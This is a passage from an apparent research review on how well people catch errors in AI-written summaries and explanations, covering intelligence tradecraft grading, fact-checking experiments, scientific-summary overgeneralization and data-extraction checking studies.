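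The model can also do the organizing itself. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, built *evidence trees* from three sets of 41 to 111 reports. For each new report, a model wrote a short statement of the evidence, searched the tree for related statements, and combined those that belonged together into a hypothesis, with the original statements attached beneath it. The trees helped the models separate relevant reports from irrelevant ones, but the models were still much better at summarizing than at drawing inferences. In one puzzle, the documents contained hints that a container ship was carrying a bomb, but the models described the people and events without suggesting that the cargo might be dangerous.

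That was a limit of the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Preliminary tests with o1, an early reasoning model, went substantially better, and today's models are far more capable than any of these. Better inference makes the reports more useful, but it also means that more of what the overseer reads is the model's own conclusions, which no single document states.

An evidence tree could help with that, because each hypothesis sits above the statements it came from, and an overseer could open those statements one by one. Yousuf and colleagues used the tree as a memory for the model and did not test it as a display for people. Tang and colleagues suggest that a whiteboard could link a summary to its source material, as later tools for checking summaries do. They note that users of their own setup would have to check the report line by line for missing facts and wrong guesses.

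## Intelligence reports graded against tradecraft standards

US intelligence agencies judge a report on more than the facts that Tang and colleagues scored. Under standards called *analytic tradecraft*, they also check whether it gives the sources of its claims, the analyst's level of confidence, and other possible explanations for the evidence. A summary can fail most of these standards even if all its facts are right.

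Congress required such standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) recalls that evidence of his fabrications never reached policymakers. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the intelligence agencies.)

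### What a short summary puts at risk

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out nine tradecraft standards in its 2015 directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203). The first column below paraphrases them. The other two are inferences about AI-written summaries, not test results.

| Standard | How a short AI summary could fail it | What an evidence view could add |
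|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Leaves out who said something, when, and how they knew | The document, with its date and origin |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Turns "likely" into "will", or drops the reason for doubt | The original wording |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Merges a fact and an inference into one sentence | A way to see which statements have a source |
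| Analyze alternatives | Keeps only the leading explanation | Evidence for the others |
| Show relevance and implications | Misjudges what the reader needs | Little |
| Argue clearly and logically | Keeps the conclusion but omits contrary evidence | The contrary documents |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Ignores earlier reports | Earlier reports in date order |
| Make accurate judgments | Adds errors of its own | A way to check each claim |
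| Use visuals where appropriate | Drops maps and charts | The maps and charts |

Summaries are most likely to leave out sources, uncertainty and alternatives, because these take up space without changing the main message. Suppose twenty reports on the mobile facilities all relied on Curveball. A summary could describe all twenty correctly without mentioning that they shared a source. Adding links to the reports might make this worse, since twenty links look like twenty independent confirmations. To avoid this, the display would have to show where each report got its information.

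The directive assigns words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment, and may not state both in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "The shipment is likely to contain weapons. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant." Someone shortening the report would be tempted to merge those sentences or cut the second. If they cut it, the reader wouldn't know how easily one more report could change the odds.

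Alternative explanations are also an obvious thing to cut from a summary, and nothing in the remaining text would look wrong. A reader could find the evidence for them in an evidence view, but would have to go looking. Listing rival explanations with their evidence would probably help more than attaching links to the preferred explanation.

Nobody has established how often models make these mistakes in intelligence work. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how anyone could verify that a model's summaries comply with the standards. People usually check a human analyst's report by grading it.

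### Fifteen graders and 64 reports

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether graders agree. They recruited 15 people who had experience marking essays and had, or were working towards, a research degree in the humanities. The graders spent two hours practicing with ODNI's scoring guide and discussing their differences until they agreed on how to apply it. Each then graded the same 64 reports over four days without consulting the others.

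The reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. Graders used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgments because there were no earlier reports. Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between graders.

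| Number of graders whose scores were averaged | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

With a single grader, little more than a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports. By the usual conventions, that is poor agreement, and agreement among three graders is just about good. Dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three graders to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

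ODNI's own procedure also uses three people, but two of them agree on a grade and the third checks it (van Gelder 2019, *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*). Marcoci's team averaged independent scores, so its figure for three graders may not apply to ODNI's procedure. Professional evaluators could be more consistent than essay markers, but real reports are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles. Lack of training does not easily explain the low figure, because Marcoci's graders had been trained. In earlier experiments, reported in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) found that basic training improved agreement among graders and brought their scores closer to experts' scores.

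Several graders thought that the guide encouraged box-ticking. One said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when a report did this badly. Another pointed out that a report that gave a probability without explanation could score better than one that explained it incorrectly.

### If a tool raises the score

These results make it hard to show that a tool improves tradecraft. One problem is noise. Measured in standard deviations, a true improvement in quality shrinks in the scores by the square root of the agreement figure:

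- Observed improvement = true improvement × √agreement

An improvement of half a standard deviation would appear as 0.39 standard deviations with three graders per report and 0.30 with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 63 reports written with the tool and 63 without if grading were perfect. They would need about 103 of each with three graders per report and 171 with one. These numbers apply when different people grade different reports. If the same people graded every report, researchers would need fewer, because a harsh grader would mark down both groups.

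Graders may also all reward the wrong thing, and adding more graders can't fix that. Language models are very good at producing sections headed "Assumptions" and "Alternative explanations". If graders give points for headings, an AI-assisted report will score higher whether or not its reasoning is better, and fifteen graders may well agree on the inflated score. Hiding which reports used the tool wouldn't help, because the headings would still be there.

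Even a genuine improvement in the score might not mean better conclusions. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out that the directive assumes that graders can apply the standards consistently, that high scores reflect good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They found some support for the first two assumptions and left the third for later work. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that tradecraft norms came from respected insiders who rarely tested them, and that current practices could be making analysis worse.

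Van Gelder notes that graders could instead start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults. That seems better suited to overseeing AI, because someone checking a summary needs to notice when a caveat is missing, and a total score might not reflect the omission. Researchers could measure an error detection rate by removing caveats from some summaries and counting how many readers notice.

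### Fixed steps or a flexible tool

Agencies have also tried to improve analysts' reasoning as they work, using methods such as the analysis of competing hypotheses. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) developed a web application called TRACE for this purpose and reported that a light structure worked better than a rigid one.

In a later experiment, the TRACE team compared people reasoning unaided, people following a technique with a fixed order of steps, and people using TRACE, which let them work more flexibly. TRACE users produced higher-quality reasoning than either other group. The participants were online workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, so professional analysts might respond differently. A setup mistake also let people in a control group add comments to the source material in 40 cases. If commenting helps people reason, this would have made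 TRACE's advantage look smaller than it was.

The team judged the quality of reasoning, not whether the conclusions were right. Richards Heuer, who developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, defended that choice in 2009, arguing that accuracy is hard to determine when judgments are probabilistic and depend on what was known at the time. His argument is fair for forecasts but much less persuasive for an overseer comparing a summary with existing documents, because whether the summary matches them usually has a definite answer.

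### Comments on the analyst's own draft

IARPA's REASON program, announced in January 2023, aims to give analysts AI help without having the AI write their reports. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker. As the analyst writes, it suggests relevant evidence missing from the draft, including contrary evidence, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. It is also meant to help analysts work out which explanation has the most support.

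In Patterson and colleagues' rocket exercise, such a tool might have shown analysts the later article reporting that managers would rebuild the lost satellites. It is also promising that the analyst forms a view before seeing the suggestions, unlike Layton's pilots, who got an automatic route at the start.

An analyst who has finished a draft may still not want to hear about contrary evidence, or may drop a correct conclusion because of a bad comment. I worry most about paragraphs that get no comments, because analysts could take silence as approval, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag.

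IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on REASON and to have an independent team test whether the technology helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. IARPA's public descriptions give these aims but no results, and there was "no guarantee of success", according to the 2023 announcement. The testers will need a reliable way to grade reports.

### SmartBook and the sources nobody opened

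Other projects have the model write the first draft. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns news articles into situation reports, mostly about the war in Ukraine. GPT-4 writes questions about each major event, such as how well Ukraine's air defenses can stop Russian missiles. Other models pick out the five most relevant passages for each question, and GPT-4 summarizes them with citations. The reader can go from a claim to its source passage and see a rating of the news outlet's political bias.

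Ten analysts, all with military backgrounds, tried the system. At first they examined the sources closely, but they checked less as they got used to it. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Two members of Canadian government boards also tried the system. They mainly read the summaries and treated the sources as secondary.

Checking less is sensible if the summaries are reliable, but these were not quite reliable enough. Although 97% of sentences had citations, an automated check found that the cited passages fully supported only 69% of sentences, and that about 65% of citations were relevant. The check used a language model, which also makes mistakes, but a person reached broadly similar conclusions. An experienced analyst edited 94 summaries to professional standards and found that more than half lacked important information and 18.6% contained inaccuracies.

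Reddy and colleagues emphasize that this analyst deleted only 2.3% of the text and left 15% of the summaries unchanged. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious an error is. One of their published examples, about a missile attack on the city of Dnipro, lists "a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko" among the dead. Tymoshenko was a male official in the Ukrainian president's office, and presumably announced the deaths. An editor could fix this by deleting two words, but an uncorrected report would name him as a victim instead of as the source.

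The SmartBook study did not test whether the ten analysts noticed errors like that one, so SmartBook's effect on error detection is unknown. Today's models make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4 did. This should improve the reports but could also lead readers to check them even less.

### Planted sentences and missing ones

Links help analysts catch a model's mistakes, but analysts also need them for a more basic reason. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy et al., 2025) states that analysts can't put anything in a report unless they know its source. The paper comes from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, which has hosted several projects on AI summaries for analysts.

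*SummShaper*, by Harrison, Evans and colleagues, placed a summary beside its source document. Clicking a citation scrolled the document to the relevant sentence and drew a line between the two. Five analysts each received five summaries, three of which contained two made-up sentences. One of these sentences stated that a research program would build an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy.

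Harrison and colleagues report that the analysts mentioned the false sentences "in many instances", but give no detection rate. A rate would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers invited general comments and never asked the analysts to mark errors. An analyst might have noticed a false sentence and not mentioned it. The study also had no group without links, so the analysts might have done just as well with an ordinary summary and the document.

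The analysts did report practical problems. One liked being able to check a sentence against its source but found the links distracting. Another said that when a sentence had several sources, it was hard to tell which one supported which part, so checking took longer. A third felt the summary was missing a lot of information.

That third comment describes a limit of links in general. Following a citation will usually expose a sentence the model invented, but readers can't click on a caveat the model left out. Missing information was the most common fault in SmartBook's summaries, and it is also the main concern of the standards on uncertainty and alternatives. An interface could instead highlight the parts of the source that the summary does not cover. This would show readers where to look for omissions, though they would still have to judge which ones matter.

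### What analysts remember a day later

A summary may also affect how well analysts spot problems in the next document they read. Anderson's *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025) describes a small feasibility study, also at the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, of what analysts remembered from full texts and summaries. Analysts recalled more details from full texts, and they more often combined material from summaries into broad statements about several documents.

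Broad statements are useful for an overview, but contradictions often involve details. To notice that two articles disagreed about the guidance units, the analyst in the rocket exercise had to remember such a detail. Someone who remembered only that "the guidance system failed" would have had nothing to compare. Anderson's study measured memory, not judgment, so it is plausible but unproven that people who remember only broad statements miss more contradictions.

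The evidence for summaries is stronger when analysts use them to decide what to read. *SUMMAC* (Mani, Klein and House, 2002) found that automatic summaries as short as 17% of the original roughly halved the time people took to decide whether a news article was relevant, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The risk is also smaller, because an analyst who misjudges relevance misses one article, while an error in a summary that replaces the article can end up in the report.

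### Doubts about the source and doubts about the model

An AI-written summary can misstate its sources, which adds a kind of uncertainty that ICD 203 was not designed for. A reader who sees only "70% confidence" can't tell whether the model accurately summarized an unreliable informant or garbled a reliable one. Opening the original is enough to catch a garbled summary, but checking an unreliable informant requires another source.

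*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), another project from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, explores how a system that retrieves and summarizes documents could convey both kinds of doubt. It is design work and does not establish whether analysts judge better when they see the two separately. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a planned study of how analysts currently interpret information about an AI's uncertainty. That seems like the right place to start, since showing two uncertainties doesn't help if readers ignore both or mix them up.

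### An objection about framing

Some intelligence professionals argue more broadly that by the time an analyst starts checking an AI's text, the model has already influenced how the analyst frames the problem and which explanations seem worth considering. Better links and confidence labels would not answer this objection. They also say the model's fluent style makes weak hypotheses sound authoritative. If everyone uses similar models, analysts may converge on the same mainstream interpretation, and junior analysts may miss the arguments with senior colleagues that would have taught them to think differently.

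The June 2026 version of this argument is based on theories of how thinking is distributed across people and tools, and on earlier automation research such as Parasuraman and Manzey's. It includes no measurements of analysts using AI. It also includes the claim that language models cannot generate new knowledge, which is now plainly false. The concern about framing doesn't depend on that claim, and a model that reasons well could influence analysts even more.

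The concern is reasonable, and researchers could test it fairly cheaply. They could give some analysts an AI-written summary before they write down their first hypotheses and give others the same summary afterwards, then compare how many plausible alternatives each group considers. Proponents suggest labeling the AI's contributions and keeping logs, which would help an agency work out later how a mistake happened but seem unlikely to help an analyst think of an explanation that the model left out. Requiring someone to argue for an alternative, which proponents also recommend, is more likely to do that.

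## Fact-checkers given full webpages or AI summaries of them

Fact-checking is a convenient way to test summaries because professionals have already rated the claims, so researchers can see whether people who read a summary reach the right answer. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, gave one group full webpages as evidence and another group AI-written summaries of the same pages. The participants were paid online workers, not professional fact-checkers.

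### Two hundred people and 120 political claims

The claims came from PolitiFact, a US website that rates statements by politicians and other public figures on six levels: Pants on Fire, False, Mostly False, Half True, Mostly True and True. Roitero and colleagues took 20 claims from each level and used a search engine to find at least ten webpages about each claim. They recruited 100 people in the United States for each group. Each person rated one claim from every level, plus two easy claims to check that they were paying attention. Each group therefore rated each of the 120 claims five times, for a total of 600 ratings.

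Both groups saw a list of titles and short snippets, as in a search engine. Clicking a result opened the full page for one group and the summary for the other, so the summary group had no link to the original text. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote each summary as a list of five or more points. It was given the claim and asked for points related to it, but wasn't asked for a verdict. It was also asked for responses that were "positive in nature", even though half the claims were at least mostly false.

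| | Full webpages | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that matched PolitiFact's, of 600 | 187 (31%) | 185 (31%) |
| Average error, in levels | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Claims where the most common rating matched | 42% | 38% |
| Total time for 600 ratings | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Opened exactly one source per claim | 87% | 85% |

An error detection rate can also be calculated from the published counts by treating the bottom three levels as false and the top three as true. By this measure, the summaries did not make judgments visibly worse. People with full pages rated 59% of the false claims as false, compared with 62% for people with summaries. They wrongly rated 20% of the true claims as false, compared with 22% for people with summaries.

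However, the summary group more often rated fully true claims as False or Pants on Fire, doing so in 15 of 100 ratings, compared with 5 in the full-page group. This difference may be due to chance, since it is one of many between the groups, and others favored the summaries.

Summaries saved 19 seconds per rating, enough for people to rate about 15% more claims in the same time. (Roitero and colleagues conclude that people completed nearly twice as many, but their own figures don't support this.) That is a small saving for replacing whole webpages with a few bullet points, probably because most people given full pages only skimmed them. About 85% of people in both groups opened only the first source in the list, and the full-page group spent less than two and a half minutes on each claim. So the experiment probably compares summaries with skimmed pages more than with carefully read ones.

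### What "comparable accuracy" rests on

Roitero and colleagues call the two groups' accuracy comparable because they found no statistically significant difference. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss. With 600 ratings per group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 31% to about 24%, but only about a one in five chance of detecting a fall to 28%, which would mean losing a tenth of the correct ratings. They would have needed roughly 3,600 ratings per group to detect that smaller fall reliably. These estimates treat the ratings as independent, which is not quite right because each person gave several.

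The average error shows the same problem. The 95% confidence interval runs from summaries being 0.11 levels better to 0.17 levels worse. That range is wide given that people with full pages did only 0.23 levels better than they would have by ignoring the evidence and always answering "Half True" (an average error of 1.27 levels versus 1.5). The results are therefore compatible with summaries doing no harm, and also with summaries removing most of that improvement.

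The study also had no group without evidence. If people rated claims mainly from the snippets and what they already believed, what they found behind the link wouldn't matter much. People in both groups called the evidence "very useful" or "extremely useful" for more than 60% of ratings, but that doesn't show that the evidence changed their answers.

People with summaries agreed with each other more, a statistically significant difference. This is not necessarily an advantage, because people who read different parts of a long page tend to make different mistakes, which a majority vote can partly cancel out. But a detail missing from a summary is missing for everyone. The most common rating scored lower with summaries (38% against 42%), which would fit this explanation, but the difference is only about five claims.

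So the experiment is fairly good evidence that summaries don't make people much less accurate if they would otherwise skim one page, but weak evidence about overseers who would otherwise read the source properly.

### Passages, explanations and both sides

An earlier experiment did include a group without evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used 200 claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles to be hard to judge. Half were false. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each:

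- One group saw only the claim.
- Another saw ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search model, about 1,900 words in total.
- A third saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had read those passages and gave a verdict with reasons.
- A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
- The last group saw the passages together with the single explanation, which cited them.

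The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table sorts the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
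| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages, and 59% with neither. They took less than half as long with the explanation as with the passages. But people who read the explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. Those who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so the explanation added 14 percentage points of overreliance. These figures are imprecise because each person saw only about four wrong explanations.

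The two groups given passages differed only in whether they also had an explanation, which makes them especially useful to compare. Adding a correct explanation raised accuracy from 79% to 87%, and adding a wrong one lowered it from 54% to 43%, though neither difference is statistically clear with 16 people per group. People given both took slightly longer than those given passages alone, so they don't seem to have skipped the evidence. Layton's pilots likewise had all the weather data, and several still chose the computer's bad route.

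Si and colleagues write in their introduction that adding passages significantly reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but in their own test the rise in accuracy from 35% to 43% was not significant. Showing both sides made people significantly more accurate when the single explanation was wrong, but significantly less accurate when it was right.

### Would a better model help?

Some of the clues that helped people would probably disappear with a better model. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both as facts. With two-sided explanations, 27% of the reasons people gave were that both sides reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. Current models make fewer such mistakes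 and are better at defending a false claim.

Better models also raise people's overall accuracy with explanations, even if people become no better at spotting errors. If people behaved exactly as in the table, they would be more accurate with explanations than with passages whenever fewer than about 30% of the explanations were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, people would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages, but those with explanations would still miss 65% of the errors. Someone who just wants to know whether a claim is true should probably read the explanation, but an overseer, whose job is to find the 5%, has more reason to read the passages.

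The passages had a drawback too. People were more confident with them than with the explanation alone, including when they were wrong.

Other fact-checking experiments have found that AI verdicts can mislead people. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong AI labels misled online workers, although the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that AI fact-checks of political headlines could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

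Roitero's summaries may have done no visible harm because they gave no verdict. But the two main experiments also used different claims, models and kinds of evidence. To test this explanation properly, Si's team would have needed to give another group a neutral summary of the same ten passages. Later work with people rating chatbot claims compares a wider range of displays.

### How a neutral summary can mislead

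A summary can mislead without taking a side if it drops the words that limit a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One text reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. It left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, so a fact-checker reading that sentence would find no evidence against a claim that dulaglutide helps teenagers lose weight.

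Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, such as "patients benefit" instead of "75% of patients benefited".
- It stated the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

By this definition, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Broad conclusions were much more common in the models' summaries of the same abstracts, and most of the models drew them even more often when asked not to introduce inaccuracies.

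| Summaries with a broad conclusion, of 100 | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries.

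These numbers overstate how often a reader would be misled. The definition counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", which few readers would notice. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions. The effect may also depend on the reader, because *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified generalizations differently.

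Newer models still alter how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, several of them small, to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. For example, one rewrite presented a possible explanation for a finding on a chest scan as definite. Another model scored the rewrites, but its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical person's were.

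The changes can also build up. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. That could matter wherever a model summarizes other models' summaries. Belem and colleagues tested single sentences, so the task required little cutting. Shortening a longer text can remove more. For example, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove the speakers' conversational hedges.

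Some recent models can also err in the other direction, by weakening claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from research papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked only for polishing, but a request for scientific accuracy was enough to produce most of it. The study tested revision rather than summarization, so summaries might not show the same pattern. If they do, readers won't know whether a qualification such as "may" came from the source or the model.

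Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a tool that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records. It learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include by training on summaries they wrote before language models were widely used. It lists important sentences that an AI-written summary does not cover, which takes about 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Lin and Welch tested how well the tool predicts clinicians' choices, not whether doctors catch more omissions when they use it. The tool will presumably also miss anything that clinicians habitually left out.

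### A summary above the search results

The people who read Roitero's summaries couldn't open the original pages. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested summaries whose sources readers could open. They added a short AI-written overview of the top five results, with numbered links to each, to a search engine for social science. Ten social scientists and 20 students each did two ten-minute searches, one with the overview and one without, and saved any papers or datasets that seemed relevant.

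| Average rating | Without overview | With overview | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 28.9 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.11 | 5.39 | 0.79 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.90 | 5.37 | 0.48 |
| Confidence in choosing results (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.43 | 0.79 |

All four differences favored the overview, but none was statistically significant. With 30 people, the researchers had a good chance of detecting only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, roughly twice the size of those they observed. Participants reported less mental demand with the overview (p = 0.04), but this was one of six parts of the workload scale, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

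Participants opened 3.8 results per search with the overview and 4.7 without it, a difference that was also not significant. The drop came entirely from searches on topics they already knew. On assigned topics they opened slightly more results with the overview, so there is no clear sign that it discouraged them from opening sources.

Before the experiment, three of the researchers checked ten test overviews against the search results. GPT-4o mini, the model used in the experiment, wrote the overviews. Five were correct, four were partly correct and one was incorrect. Two of the ten left out one of the five search results.

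Half the participants preferred the version with the overview, eight preferred the version without it, and seven had no preference. One of the eight said they would have to check the overview anyway, "so it feels redundant". Schott and colleagues had no expert ratings of which results were relevant, so they couldn't tell whether participants chose better sources with the overview, or whether the participants' slightly higher confidence was justified. Sessions were fixed at ten minutes, so the overview could not save anyone time. Saving time was the main benefit of the short news summaries in Mani and colleagues' SUMMAC tests.

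## Readers checking answers extracted from articles

Scientists increasingly use AI to turn articles into data. A biologist might have a model read several hundred papers and fill in a table showing where each study took place and what threatened the animal. The person who then checks the table has a definite answer to accept or reject, unlike the social scientists who used AI overviews when choosing search results, so researchers can count how many wrong answers the checker accepts.

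*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for this kind of work. A person checking an answer can see the three paragraphs of the article that best match it, or ask a language model for an explanation that points to relevant paragraphs. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared two very similar aids with the full article.

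### Fifteen answers, some of them wrong

The CSIRO researchers recruited 162 US adults online and put 54 in each of three groups. Each person checked 15 AI-generated answers, five for each of three popular-science articles. The answers covered the location of the study, the digital technology used, threats to the animal, the main finding and recommended actions. Readers marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each group had a different aid:

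- The full-text group could open the whole article.
- The passages group saw three paragraphs from the article. BM25, a standard search formula, picked them by matching words, with more weight on rare ones.
- The explanation group saw a language model's reasons for the answer.

The researchers used answers with known errors and fixed the share of wrong answers at 30%, so each reader saw four or five on average. They prompted the model to justify the answer, so a wrong answer could come with reasons to believe it. Readers could reasonably expect a more independent check, because their instructions said "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct.

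| | Full text | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Both aids saved time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Readers with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, so they must have accepted many wrong ones, even though the explanation seems useful when judged by accuracy and speed alone.

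The averages are enough to estimate how many. Let *r* be the share of right answers that readers accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

- acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*
- accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *r* and leaves 0.6*w* − 0.3, so

*w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

For the explanation group, that is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.60. These readers accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers and caught 40%. The same averages give the share of right answers that each group rejected.

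| Approximate, calculated from the averages | Full text | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The researchers excluded some responses, so the share of wrong answers in the final data may not be exactly 30%. A share of 28% or 32% would change the detection rates by only about two percentage points. The researchers also compared accuracy on wrong answers directly, and the explanation group did significantly worse than the full-text group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the passages group (by 1.78), which fits the order of the calculated rates.

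### More lenient, or worse at judging?

Readers with explanations caught half as many errors as readers with passages, but their overall accuracy was only 2.3 points lower because they rarely rejected correct answers. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, readers with passages would miss about 6 errors and reject 11 correct answers, while readers with explanations would miss 18 and reject one.

At this error rate, passages are better if a missed error does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only 5% of answers were wrong and readers behaved the same way, a missed error would have to be nearly seven times as harmful as a false rejection for passages to be better. An error in a drug dose in a medical dataset could easily be that harmful, but an error in the location of a possum study probably wouldn't be.

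Signal detection theory has a measure, *d′*, of how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they reject answers in general:

*d′* = *z*(error detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. From the calculated rates, *d′* is about 2.0 for full text, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. So the explanations seem to have made readers much more lenient but only slightly worse at telling right from wrong. Similarly, readers with passages caught more errors than readers with the full article mainly because they were more suspicious. These values are rough because they come from group averages and because a small error in a false rejection rate as low as 2% changes *d′* noticeably.

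If leniency is most of the problem, making readers stricter might be enough, for example by telling them how many errors to expect. But the "Verify" prompt didn't help Skitka's students, so a general warning may not work.

The CSIRO researchers treat an acceptance rate near 70% as a sign of appropriate reliance. The full-text group accepted 71.5% of answers, but it still made mistakes. It accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers and rejected some right ones, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. The researchers explain the difference between the aids by the stages of automation, since passages only gather information, while the study's explanations also recommended a decision.

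### Single facts and longer answers

Two of the five answers for each article, the location and the technology, were single facts. The other three were lists or short summaries, which the researchers call *synthesized* answers. For single facts, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesized answers, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with explanations. They were also more accurate than readers with passages, but not significantly (p = 0.08).

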